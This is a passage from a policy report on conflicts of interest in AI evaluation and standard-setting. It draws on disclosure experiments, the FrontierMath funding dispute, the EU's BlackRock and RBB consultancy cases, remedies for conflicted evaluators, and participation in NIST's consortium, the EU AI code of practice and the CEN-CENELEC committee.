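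The Quincy Institute also describes how the Center for American Progress changed a draft statement on the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The draft called for consequences for Saudi Arabia, but the think tank removed the call after an internal email exchange. It had previously received more than $500,000 a year from the United Arab Emirates, a Saudi ally. The money may have been the reason, or staff may have thought the call unwise. The Quincy Institute says its own funding data do not imply causation.

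Research on AI academics has mostly counted how many take company money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. A rule against any such tie would therefore exclude many of the academics an agency might want. The count does not show whether the money affected their work. Testing that would require a study like the one Bertrand and colleagues did on regulation, using the dates of grants to individual AI researchers.

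### The jar of coins

Many rules on conflicts of interest assume that people who know about a conflict can correct for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, using an experiment with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in full.

The researchers recruited 147 students and made each one an adviser or an estimator. Six jars each held between $10.01 and $27.06. An adviser examined a jar closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value. Estimators could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess.

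There were three groups of advisers. The first earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the estimator knew this. The second earned more, up to $5.50, when the estimator guessed too high, and the estimator did not know this. The third had the same incentive as the second, but a note in large bold type under their advice told the estimator about it.

| Average | Paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
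|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators trusted the advice less, but the gap between their guesses and the suggestions grew by less than $2.50, which was too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Estimators, whom disclosure should have protected, made larger errors and earned less, while their advisers earned more, although the differences in pay were only marginally statistically significant.

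A weakness of the experiment was that people tended to undervalue the jars, which were worth $18.16 on average, so inflated advice sometimes moved a guess closer to the truth. The average guess with disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, but only because guesses that were far too high and far too low cancelled out.

Cain and the same colleagues dealt with this by asking 261 people to estimate the sale prices of four real houses, which sold for about $190,000 on average. Each adviser kept the same partner for all four rounds and so had a reputation to protect. Advisers with an incentive to push the price up suggested $236,137 on average when the incentive was secret and $255,394 when they had to disclose it.

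Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate more because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone they have warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both explanations and concluded that each can make advice more biased.

### When advisers could refuse the conflict

Advisers in the coin and house experiments could not choose how they were paid, but some advisers in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) could. Each adviser knew how many dots were filled in on a large grid. The person they advised saw only a small corner of the grid and won $5 for guessing within ten dots of the right number. Advisers with a conflict of interest earned more if that person guessed too high. In the paper's second and third experiments, advisers could turn down this arrangement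 and earn $5 for an accurate guess instead.

| Experiment | Disclosure | Advisers with the conflict | Average advice above the true number | Guesses within ten dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no choice | None | All | 29 dots | 28% |
| 1: no choice | Required | All | 92 dots | 13% |
| 2: could refuse | None | 63% | 62 dots | 14% |
| 2: could refuse | Required | 33% | 8 dots | 35% |
| 3: could refuse | None | 39% | 57 dots | 30% |
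| 3: could refuse | Required | 16% | 23 dots | 51% |
| 3: could refuse | Voluntary | 24% | 32 dots | 52% |

Disclosure backfired again when advisers could not refuse the conflict of interest, but it helped when they could, mainly because fewer of them accepted it. Those who still accepted it were no more honest. In the third experiment, their advice was about 146 dots too high on average when disclosure was compulsory.

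Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure, but the researchers told people whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Outside the study, people can easily overlook a missing statement on a think tank's website, and are more likely to notice a blank answer on a declaration form that every candidate completes.

Disclosure has had mixed effects outside the laboratory. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises studies of American laws requiring disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors. In states with such laws, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose for those who had accepted more. A federal law had little effect on average payments but concentrated the money on fewer doctors. Disclosure may have deterred the doctors who had the least money at stake.

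Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. An evaluator whose client is a developer is more likely to be sincere but slightly too generous than to lie, and that bias is much harder for a reader to correct for.

### FrontierMath and private leaderboards

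The best-known AI dispute over late disclosure concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built to test AI models. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of it. Contributors of problems learned this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Epoch AI later said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

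OpenAI may well have kept to that agreement, but outsiders could not check. The late disclosure also removed the main benefit that Sah and Loewenstein found. If the contributors had known about the funding at the start rather than in December, they could have declined to take part or asked for written limits on how OpenAI could use their work.

Naming OpenAI as the funder would not have been enough either, because readers could not have inferred from this that the company had seen the questions. Before relying on a benchmark, an official should ask who has seen the questions and answers as well as who paid for them. If OpenAI's models scored much lower on the FrontierMath problems the company could not see than on the rest, that would be a warning sign.

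Private leaderboards rank models using secret questions, which reduces the risk that developers train on the test. But some of the companies that run them also sell training data to the developers they rank. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point to Scale AI, which listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models.

Bansal and Maini simulated two such companies, using GPT-4o as the staff of one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the staff of the other. Both models answered the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two trained models' answers to about 800 new questions. The model trained on GPT-4o's answers won 51% of the comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but 39% when Claude was. No money was at stake and no questions had been leaked, but each judge still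 favoured answers that resembled its own.

Human experts might show less of this bias, since earlier research had found that AI models favour their own writing. Bansal and Maini also said they did not see the effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. They want evaluators to publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" about their dealings with developers. The paper's first page discloses that Maini was affiliated with DatologyAI, a company that curates training data. Readers of a financial statement would learn that a company both writes training data and judges models, but not how far to adjust its scores. Employing different people for the two jobs would address the cause more directly.

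Recent work on AI evaluation deals more with what to disclose than with whether disclosure works. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record which version of a system they tested and what they left out. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that gifts and grants helped pay for their report, and direct readers to a web page for the donors' names. They also disclose that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft. They recommend more government and charitable money for testing done outside AI companies, and list RAND among the organisations that do such work. A careful reader can find these interests but has to work out alone whether any affected the advice. No one appears to have tested whether such disclosures help officials judge AI research more accurately.

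### What carries over to an agency with expert staff

An agency with its own testers can check much more than a student who sees a jar for ten seconds or a doctor who reads about a sponsored drug trial and cannot rerun it. The agency can ask for the model's raw answers, look for scoring mistakes and repeat part of a test. This advantage depends on access to the model and on staff time, which the American centre has less of than its British counterpart.

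Expertise alone is weaker protection. In research that Cain cites, professional estate agents' valuations moved with the asking price, even though they were supposed to judge the house itself. Warnings may not help much either. Cain and Moore showed 112 students figures that were 50% too high or too low before asking them to estimate quantities such as the US population. Some students also read that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The misleading figures shifted the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. An official can guard against this by writing down a rough expectation before opening the partner's report. In their 2011 paper, Cain and colleagues also found that people discount biased advice better when they see unbiased advice beside it, so it is worth paying for a small second opinion on an important test.

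A correction borrowed from medicine, such as marking down every sponsored AI evaluation by a third, would be unsound because AI funders can want different results. Oostrom's 49% applies to psychiatric drugs, whose makers nearly always want the same result. An AI developer may want its model to look powerful to customers and harmless to regulators, and a donor who worries about AI may prefer an alarming result to a reassuring one. Before adjusting a finding, officials have to work out which way a conflict of interest would bias it, and two honest officials could disagree about the direction.

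The most useful lesson from the experiments is that the timing of disclosure matters. A partner that knows it must declare its ties before the agency chooses can still turn down a consulting job from a developer or pay for its own computing. But it usually has to depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model. Disclosing that dependence may do little to improve the partner's behaviour, and could even make it feel freer to favour the developer, so the agency needs stronger safeguards than a declaration.

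## Deciding whether to exclude, restrict or accept a conflicted partner

An official who finds a conflict of interest can reject the partner, change its funding or duties, or accept it and disclose the tie to readers. US procurement rules direct contracting officers to avoid or reduce significant conflicts, and to refuse a bidder only if they can do neither and have given it a chance to respond. According to a court ruling cited by the European Ombudsman (2020), EU officials can exclude a bidder only over a real conflict, not a hypothetical one. Officials still have to decide which remedy is enough for a particular tie.

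### Seven remedies

The remedies in this table run roughly from strongest to weakest, and officials can combine them.

| Remedy | Cost | What it fails to cure | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the partner | Lost expertise, and delay if nobody else is suitable | Ties or weak skills among the remaining candidates | Other testers find a danger that the replacement missed |
| Sell shares or refuse certain money | Lost income, which may raise the partner's price | Loyalty, friendships and hopes of later work | Money from the same source arrives through another organisation or soon after the contract ends |
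| Divide the work | Coordination and staff time | Bias in the part the partner keeps | Results change when someone else redoes that part |
| Set up an internal barrier | Separate staff, systems and audits | The interest that the whole organisation shares | Access logs or staff moves reveal contact across the barrier |
| Recuse a person | One expert's knowledge | The organisation's own ties, and colleagues' deference | The person's comments turn up in emails or drafts |
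| Hire a second evaluator | A second fee and a second grant of access | A funder or blind spot that both evaluators share | A later test contradicts both |
| Disclose the tie and do nothing else | Very little | The bias itself | Findings keep favouring the funder |

Exclusion makes most sense when a partner would be judging its own work, such as a safeguard it helped to design.

A partner can refuse a developer's money, but it cannot make a donor sell shares in that developer. The refusal has to last longer than the contract, perhaps until a year after the final report, because a developer could otherwise reward a favourable report with a large order the month after publication.

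Recusal works well when a researcher is married to someone at the developer, but badly when the person with the conflict runs the organisation. If Jason Matheny had recused himself from a RAND project for NIST in 2023, the researchers would still have known that their chief executive sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

A second evaluator does not have to repeat all of the first one's work. Suppose the first scored 400 answers and got 20 of them wrong in the developer's favour. If the second rescored 40 answers chosen at random, it would have a nearly 90% chance of finding at least one of the errors. But rescoring would not show whether the questions were too easy, so someone also has to review the test's design.

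Disclosure alone is enough for a small tie, such as a conference trip that a developer paid for two years ago. The coin and dot experiments are a good reason to do more when a tie might change a finding.

### BlackRock and the study on sustainable banking

In July 2019 the European Commission invited bids for a study on how banks and their supervisors should deal with environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks, and it received nine offers. BlackRock Investment Management, part of the world's largest asset manager, won with an offer of €280,000, about half the Commission's estimate of €550,000. It signed the contract in March 2020.

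BlackRock was the only large investment manager among the bidders. Its group managed $7.4 trillion, including investments in large banks and fossil fuel companies. The study was meant to inform new rules for banks, and those rules could change the value of those investments.

The low price helped BlackRock's bid. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 30%. If BlackRock was the cheapest bidder and the formula from the earlier invented example applied, a rival asking for the full €550,000 would have been 14.7 points behind on price and would have needed 21 more quality points out of 100 to catch up. The Commission maintained that BlackRock's proposal was good enough to have won at a much higher price.

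Officials noticed that BlackRock's price at first looked abnormally low. They asked the company whether it received state aid, obeyed environmental and labour laws, and charged other public clients similar prices. Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, thought these questions missed the main risk, that a company might accept a low fee to gain influence over the rules or an inside view of how the Commission makes them. The Commission answered that it should not speculate about bidders' motives. O'Reilly had the better argument, because officials can ask a bidder how it will cover the full cost of the work, or compare the fee with what the bidder could gain from the outcome, without speculating about its motives.

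Commission officials made other arguments at a July 2020 meeting, according to notes published by the European Ombudsman (2020). They said that the study was largely technical and one of many on the subject, and that BlackRock invested other people's money in many industries, including renewable energy. They saw no defensible legal grounds for excluding the company.

They also gave BlackRock credit for its information barrier, which physically separated the project team from the investment business and was meant to keep information about the study from reaching it. The company's compliance department and internal and external auditors tested the barrier. No other bidder had described its safeguards in as much detail. But a bidder with no investment business has nothing to separate, so giving credit for a barrier can reward the organisation with the bigger conflict.

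O'Reilly doubted that the barrier would solve the problem. Even if no information crossed it, the project team would know what the company wanted from the new rules, and staff might move between the two sides. She distinguished bidders that want a good reputation to win more contracts, as nearly all do, from bidders with money in the market that the study will affect.

The European Ombudsman concluded that the Commission should have examined the conflict much more thoroughly. She did not find maladministration, because the EU's Financial Regulation was too vague to help officials in such a case. In her press release, *Ombudsman criticises Commission following BlackRock contract inquiry* (2020), she warned against a "tick box approach" to some contracts.

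Marsh and Gillespie (2020) reported in *EU watchdog warns of risks after BlackRock appointed as ESG advisor* that the ruling could not force the Commission to cancel the contract. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to cancel it immediately, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*. The Commission kept the contract. It published the 273-page study in August 2021, almost five months after receiving it, according to Agence Europe's *Publication of BlackRock’s report on sustainable finance reignites controversy*.

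*Europe's banks lagging on sustainability* (Jessop, 2021) reported that BlackRock's study criticised the banks for acting slowly and for having a limited understanding of their exposure to ESG risks. BlackRock invested in many of those banks, so the result did not obviously serve its own interests. But critics were at least as worried about how BlackRock might influence the new rules. Without a study by someone else, nobody can say whether a different author would have recommended tougher rules.

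### How the EU changed its rules

The Commission rewrote its internal guidance in August 2022. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with concerns* (2023) lists the main changes. The new guidance defines professional conflicting interests and gives examples, including one related to the BlackRock case. It explains when staff can reject a bidder, and how and when they should assess its interests. Staff can ask particular bidders for more information, and must judge whether any safeguards in a bid are adequate. The requirement to judge safeguards matters most for a case like BlackRock's, where officials had treated a detailed description of a barrier as a strength.

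The EU then replaced the law with *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2024/2509* (2024). *Professional conflicting interests*, from the European Union Agency for Railways, quotes the new law's definition of these interests, which includes work that only "risk[s] affecting" a bidder's independence. Officials therefore do not have to prove that bias has occurred. The European Ombudsman says the new law is meant to exclude bidders with these conflicts.

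### The merger study that the Commission cancelled

When the Commission decides whether to allow a merger, it often has to predict whether new competitors will appear or existing ones will grow. In February 2022 it hired RBB Economics, a consultancy, to find out whether such predictions had been right.

RBB had helped large companies get their mergers approved, so it had an interest in how the Commission judged mergers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Why EU Commission dumped Google's favourite consultant* (2023) adds that the firm had represented Google in three competition cases that ended in fines totalling €8.2 billion. The observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and was one of the groups that objected to the contract.

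The Commission at first defended its choice and pointed to its safeguards. According to a question from members of the European Parliament (2023), it also told campaigners that it had no legal basis to exclude consultancies advising on current merger cases. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 28 June 2023. On 27 July the Commission told RBB that it intended to end the contract, according to Table.Media's *Vestager cancels consultancy contract on digital monopolies* (2023), and it did so from 28 August.

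The Commission's reason was that people might see the study as biased. It did not accuse RBB of biased work, and the Ombudsman closed the inquiry without ruling on the conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that the tighter guidance came only after RBB had won the contract. But the Commission had ten months to review the contract under that guidance before the inquiry began, and spent part of that time defending the award.

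If RBB had been excluded at the start, it would have lost one bid. By August 2023 the contract was 18 months old, and ending it probably wasted a good deal of work. Cancelling late over appearances also gives a lot of power to outsiders, including rivals who might complain for their own reasons. An agency is in a stronger position if it has examined the tie before the award and recorded why its safeguards are enough. Campaigners have since made a similar complaint about contractors on the EU's AI code of practice, so the Commission may need such records again.

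### Applying the remedies to the invented competition

The three bidders in the invented competition scored 90 (A), 84 (B) and 70 (C) for quality. Suppose the contract lasts three years and covers dangerous biological abilities in several developers' models, including those of a company called Delta. A gets 40% of its income from a foundation whose founder owns shares in Delta. B earned 10% of last year's income from Delta itself. C has no ties to any developer.

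If the agency excludes A and B, it is left with C, or with nobody if it set a minimum quality score of 75. C would be honest but less skilled, and a weak test can give false reassurance just as a biased one can. Good tests are hard to build even for specialists, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges. Suppose that when a model has a dangerous ability, A's test detects it 85% of the time and C's test 60% of the time. A would have to hide or explain away more than 29% of the dangers it found before C became the better choice:

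1 − (0.60 ÷ 0.85) = 0.29

Nobody could know these percentages in advance for real bidders, but an official who picks C is assuming something like them. C becomes more attractive if the task is simple, or if the result has to convince people who would never trust A. C also costs €500,000 less than A, enough to pay an experienced virologist to review C's tests.

B's tie is smaller than A's but more direct, because Delta can stop buying from B if it dislikes a report. The agency should find out whether last year's payment was for a finished job or part of a continuing relationship. If B hopes for more work, the agency could ask it to refuse Delta's money until the contract ends. B, whose income is €5 million a year, could then lose €1.5 million over three years, as much as it bid for the whole contract. It might reasonably say no or ask for a higher price.

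The agency could instead let B test every model except Delta's. B would then have no opportunity to go easy on Delta, but it might still be tempted to judge Delta's competitors harshly to please Delta, its customer.

A cannot sell the founder's shares, and giving up 40% of its income might force it to close. The right decision depends on facts that the agency can ask for. If most of the founder's fortune is in Delta and the foundation decides every year whether to renew A's grant, the agency should exclude A. If the shares are a small part of a large fortune and the grant is fixed for three years, it would do better to divide the work, with A designing the tests and government staff running and scoring them:

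1. A writes the questions, model answers and marking guide without knowing which versions of the models the agency will test.
2. A biologist with no ties to Delta or the foundation reviews the design and adds a fifth of the questions, which A does not see.
3. Before any testing, the agency fixes the design and writes down what result would cause concern.
4. Government staff put the same questions to every model. Two people score each answer separately, without knowing which model produced it.
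5. A sees the results only after staff have drafted their findings. It can point out errors in writing, but staff decide what to change.

A could still favour Delta by testing skills at which Delta's model is weak, so that the model looks safe. If Delta's model looked much safer than its rivals on A's questions but not on the biologist's, the agency would have reason to examine A's choices, although with only a few questions the difference could be due to chance. A would also know most of the secret questions, so the contract should forbid it from sharing them with Delta or the foundation.

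This arrangement takes a lot of staff time and depends on government testers who know how to get a model to perform at its best, since an inexperienced team could make every model look safer than it is. Government staff also face pressures. The American centre's informal reporting line to the White House has raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Keeping the models' raw answers would let someone else rescore them later.

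Dividing the work also changes what the agency is buying. B and C bid for the whole job, and either might have made a better offer for the design alone. The agency should therefore state in the call for bids that it may keep the running and scoring for itself, and ask for a separate price for each part.

For an agency with enough skilled testers, the best choice is to have A design the tests, provided the facts about the founder and the grant are reassuring. An agency without such testers could let A do the whole job and pay C to repeat a random part of it, because repeating a test takes less skill than designing one. B is a reasonable second choice if its work for Delta is over.

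### Changing who chooses and pays evaluators

Many of these ties exist because developers choose and often pay their own evaluators. In a September 2026 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign one to each audit. Developers that opted in would pay fees into a common fund.

Under this system an auditor could not win a developer's next audit by being lenient on the current one. That would be an improvement, but an auditor could still depend on a donor with shares in the developer, so the clearinghouse would have to check for conflicts before each assignment. If only two auditors could test for virology skills, it would have little choice. And because the fees are voluntary, developers could threaten to leave. If five developers paid equal shares, losing one would cut the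 fund's income by a fifth. A compulsory fee would avoid this.

Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and that Congress should therefore make sure agencies can still oversee private auditors. But a White House that can pressure a testing agency could also pressure a federal clearinghouse that picks the auditors. A plan published in Tech Policy Press would have an independent nonprofit run a similar fund, with advice from industry and civil society. That would reduce the political risk but give developers some say over who counts as an independent assessor.

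FedRAMP, the US programme that checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies, separates the assessor from the decision-maker. A cloud company usually hires an accredited assessor to test the service and write a report. A government official then decides whether the risk is acceptable. An assessor should not test a system that it helped the company prepare.

In AI, an evaluator would similarly report what a model could do, and an official, not the evaluator, would decide whether it was too dangerous to approve. But under FedRAMP the company chooses and pays the assessor, and the official may know little beyond what is in the report. Combining FedRAMP's division of duties with the clearinghouse's power to assign auditors would address both weaknesses.

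Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a different division of responsibilities, in which the government would set safety standards and licensed private organisations would verify whether AI systems met them. Developers that opted in would gain "legal clarity". If a favourable verdict automatically brought legal protection, the verifier would in effect be making the government's decision, and developers would have even more reason to seek a lenient verifier.

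Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves between industry and auditing, which address conflicts involving staff rather than money. The EU has set periods of two years for former commissioners and three for former Commission presidents. Two years is too long for AI testers, because much of what they know about frontier models would be out of date by the time they could use it. One year would be a better compromise, with a permanent ban on assessing any system the person helped to build.

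A waiting period doesn't address shares the person keeps, or personal relationships. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, said he joined after the investigation ended. No rule about former employees would have applied to the investigator. If the investigator had promised to report a spouse's job talks, METR would at least have known about any that began during the investigation.

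### Whether strict rules would leave anyone to hire

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging what models can do. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, also found in *Ecosystem Requirements* that there were too few qualified people to meet demand, and recommended more investment in training. On this argument, excluding everyone with industry ties would leave agencies with evaluators who do not know enough.

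An agency can check this claim by looking at who bids. In the BlackRock case, eight others bid, none of them a large investment manager, so the Commission had alternatives. Alternatives were harder to find for the merger study, because many economists who understand merger control learned it by working for merging companies. A later Commission study on mergers went to Oxera, another economics consultancy that advises companies on competition. In AI testing, the claim is most likely to be true of narrow contracts. For broader ones, Curi points to contractors such as Booz Allen, which evaluate AI systems for clients, though these contractors would also have to declare their clients.

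The shortage of evaluators without ties may get worse. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, and California has created an official designation for organisations that verify AI systems, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A September 2026 accord between the White House and developers calls for outside assessments, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it does not define independence. Desai runs a company that sells assessments and would benefit from stricter standards. If developers pay for all these audits, many more evaluators will have income like B's. A rule against having any developer as a client would then exclude more of the experienced evaluators every year.

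A narrower rule can be strict while excluding fewer organisations. An agency could bar an evaluator that has Delta as a client from testing Delta's models or comparing them with others, but still use it for security research or a review of testing methods. Brundage and colleagues recommend consortia where one organisation lacks expertise. A consortium could pair a virologist who has never worked in AI with a model tester whose ties the agency has examined. Agencies can also announce limits a year or two in advance to give evaluators time to replace a developer's money, but they will have to pay more for the work if they want evaluators to do so.

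Sometimes the only organisation that can design an important test will have a serious conflict of interest. Using it under close supervision is then better than having no test. The agency should also pay a second organisation to learn the work during the contract, or it will still have only one candidate when the contract ends.

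## Outside organisations in AI standards and codes of practice

A test addresses a question of fact, such as whether a model helps people make a weapon, and the official who commissions it can look for an evaluator with no stake in the result. This rarely works for a standard, a technical document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as keeping records of an AI system's decisions. A standard also contains choices, such as how many errors to accept in software that screens job applicants, and developers, employers and applicants can reasonably disagree about them. Few people without an interest would take part in writing one, so the usual aim is to balance the interests of those who do.

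Most members of standards committees are volunteers whose employers pay for their time. If a specialist costs €600 a day and spends 50 days a year on a standard (both invented figures), four specialists cost €120,000 a year. A large developer could easily afford that, but a consumer group might struggle to pay for even one person. A committee that is open to everyone can therefore still have many more members from large developers than from consumer groups.

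### NIST's consortium

On 2 November 2023, NIST invited organisations to join the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Its staff told House aides about the two planned grants the same day. The invitation, published in the Federal Register, was open to any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. Applicants sent a letter of interest describing what they could offer. The organisations that NIST accepted signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which gave them no federal money. Organisations that could not legally sign one could ask for a different agreement.

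The Commerce Department announced more than 200 members in February 2024, and the number later passed 280. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with universities, nonprofits and state and local bodies. RAND was on the first list, and admitting it needed much less justification than a grant would have, because its membership did not keep anyone else out.

Members could join working groups on subjects such as testing models' capabilities, labelling AI-generated content and red-teaming. They could suggest methods, try out tools and comment on drafts, but NIST decided what to publish, and its guidance was voluntary. Members' influence therefore depended on how persuasive they were and whether their staff had time to attend.

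The public list of members revealed the most obvious interests, such as Microsoft's stake in guidance on AI. It was less informative about nonprofits, because NIST does not appear to have asked applicants to name their funders. A nonprofit funded by a developer could support that developer's position in a working group, and the two would appear independent of each other. Bertrand and colleagues' findings on nonprofits' comments about US regulations make this a realistic concern.

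The government can also change what a consortium works on without changing its members. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement, in which it had removed AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills it wanted and asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Members could accept the new terms or leave. It is unclear how active the consortium still was in late 2026.

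### The EU's code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes it as a tool to help companies comply while outside bodies write the technical standards.

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the *International AI Safety Report*. The Commission said it had looked for candidates with expertise, enough time for the job, and independence, including no financial interest that could affect their judgement. It also considered geography and gender balance. It published the experts' names and backgrounds but does not seem to have said who else it considered.

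Nearly a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaigners, commented on the drafts, but the chairs wrote the text. On standards committees, people with a stake usually do both. The chairs still depended on others to organise the meetings and process the comments, and the campaigners complained about the firms that the Commission hired to help.

The AI Office gave the support contract to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet) describes their case against the two consultancies. Wavestone had said in 2023 that it would work with Microsoft to introduce the Copilot assistant in French firms, and in 2024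 it received a Microsoft partner award. Intellera belongs to the Accenture group, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services.

The Commission's tender ruled out "conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance". This is similar to the EU's general rule on professional conflicting interests, under which officials need only find a risk to a contractor's independence. Wavestone's work with Microsoft seems to meet that test, or at least to require a written explanation of why it did not.

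It is harder to say what Wavestone would have wanted from the code. Stricter rules might make Copilot more expensive or delay new versions, which would hurt a firm that installs it. But they might also create work for consultants who help companies comply. Accenture's position is similar, and its ties to developers have since become closer. By October 2026 it was one of Anthropic's outside evaluators.

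A contractor that summarises a thousand people's comments has much more power over a text than one that books rooms, because the chairs could not read everything with equal care. A summary that attributes an objection to "some participants" instead of "most participants" could change a draft without anyone noticing. The AI Office could have guarded against this with little effort by having its own staff compare a random sample of the summaries with the original comments.

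The two groups had first criticised the contract in late April 2025. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they said the Commission had still not responded when they went to the Ombudsman. The Commission did deny a related claim that technology companies had more access to the drafting than other participants. Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS do not appear to have answered the complaint publicly. The allegations Kroet describes do not concern CEPS, but some of its paying members are companies, so an official would have had reason to ask about its funding too.

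The Ombudsman does not seem to have announced any outcome. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists the three AI inquiries she had open in April 2026, and none is about the contractors. One concerns possible gaps between the AI Act and the code, including on energy reporting. The Commission published the finished code in July 2025, so any later finding against the contract could not have affected the drafting.

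While the experts were drafting the code, copyright holders said it conflicted with copyright law, and technology companies said it was too restrictive. Each side has a reason to complain about any draft, so complaints from both are weak evidence about whether the code was balanced or whether the contractors favoured anyone.

### Who sits on the European standards committee

CEN and CENELEC are private bodies whose members are the national standards organisations of European countries. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Two years later the European Commission asked them to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

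These will be harmonised standards. Once the Commission has reviewed a harmonised standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the rules it covers. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that such standards form part of EU law. None of the new AI standards had reached that stage when the Commission wrote to the Ombudsman in February 2026, and the Commission was worried about the delay.

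The committee has to decide more than technical details, because the standards are supposed to reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret those rights.

Two counts of who takes part appear to contradict each other. According to Euronews (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Microsoft and IBM had four people each, Google at least three and Amazon two. Academics made up 16% and civil society 9%.

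The observatory had to do its own research because the committee has no public membership list. The Commission said in January 2025 that more than 200 experts were registered, so the observatory's count missed at least 57. If the total was 200, industry and consultancies together would make up 39% of the experts if none of the missing 57 came from them, and 68% if all did.

The other count comes from a questionnaire that the committee's own group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Yet a year earlier, the Commission had acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still in the majority.

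Different treatment of consultants could explain much of the difference. In the observatory's count, companies alone made up only 38% of the members. If the questionnaire let self-employed consultants call themselves independent, both counts could describe roughly the same committee. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to respond. Outsiders cannot check, because only participants and some officials can use the platform that holds the results.

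Even an accurate count would not measure influence well, because national standards bodies, not individual experts, vote on the final text. Working group leaders also have much influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the group writing the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This is a check on the largest companies, but small firms that sell AI may also want light rules. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group.

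The EU pays some organisations to take part. Its average annual grants, which cover all kinds of standards and not only AI, are:

- €1.65 million to Small Business Standards;
- €1.37 million to ANEC, which represents consumers;
- €833,000 to ECOS, an environmental coalition;
- €366,000 to ETUC.

At the invented costs above, four AI specialists would use a third of ETUC's grant. The money lets these groups take part, but it cannot pay for as many people as a large company can send. It also makes them partly dependent on the Commission, and they should declare this as they would any other tie.

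Pressure to finish quickly may upset the balance. ETUC (2025) reported that the technical board of CEN and CENELEC had adopted two decisions to help the committee deliver. That autumn, the board agreed to let small drafting groups complete the most delayed texts. A dozen people can finish a draft faster than a full working group, but the choice of members then matters far more.

### What committee members must disclose

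The committee discloses very little about who its experts work for. An expert's entry on its internal platform shows the national standards body that appointed them but not their employer, and consultants do not have to say which client is paying them. When participants use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, the code of conduct also asks them not to reveal who provided it or whom that person works for, unless that person agrees.

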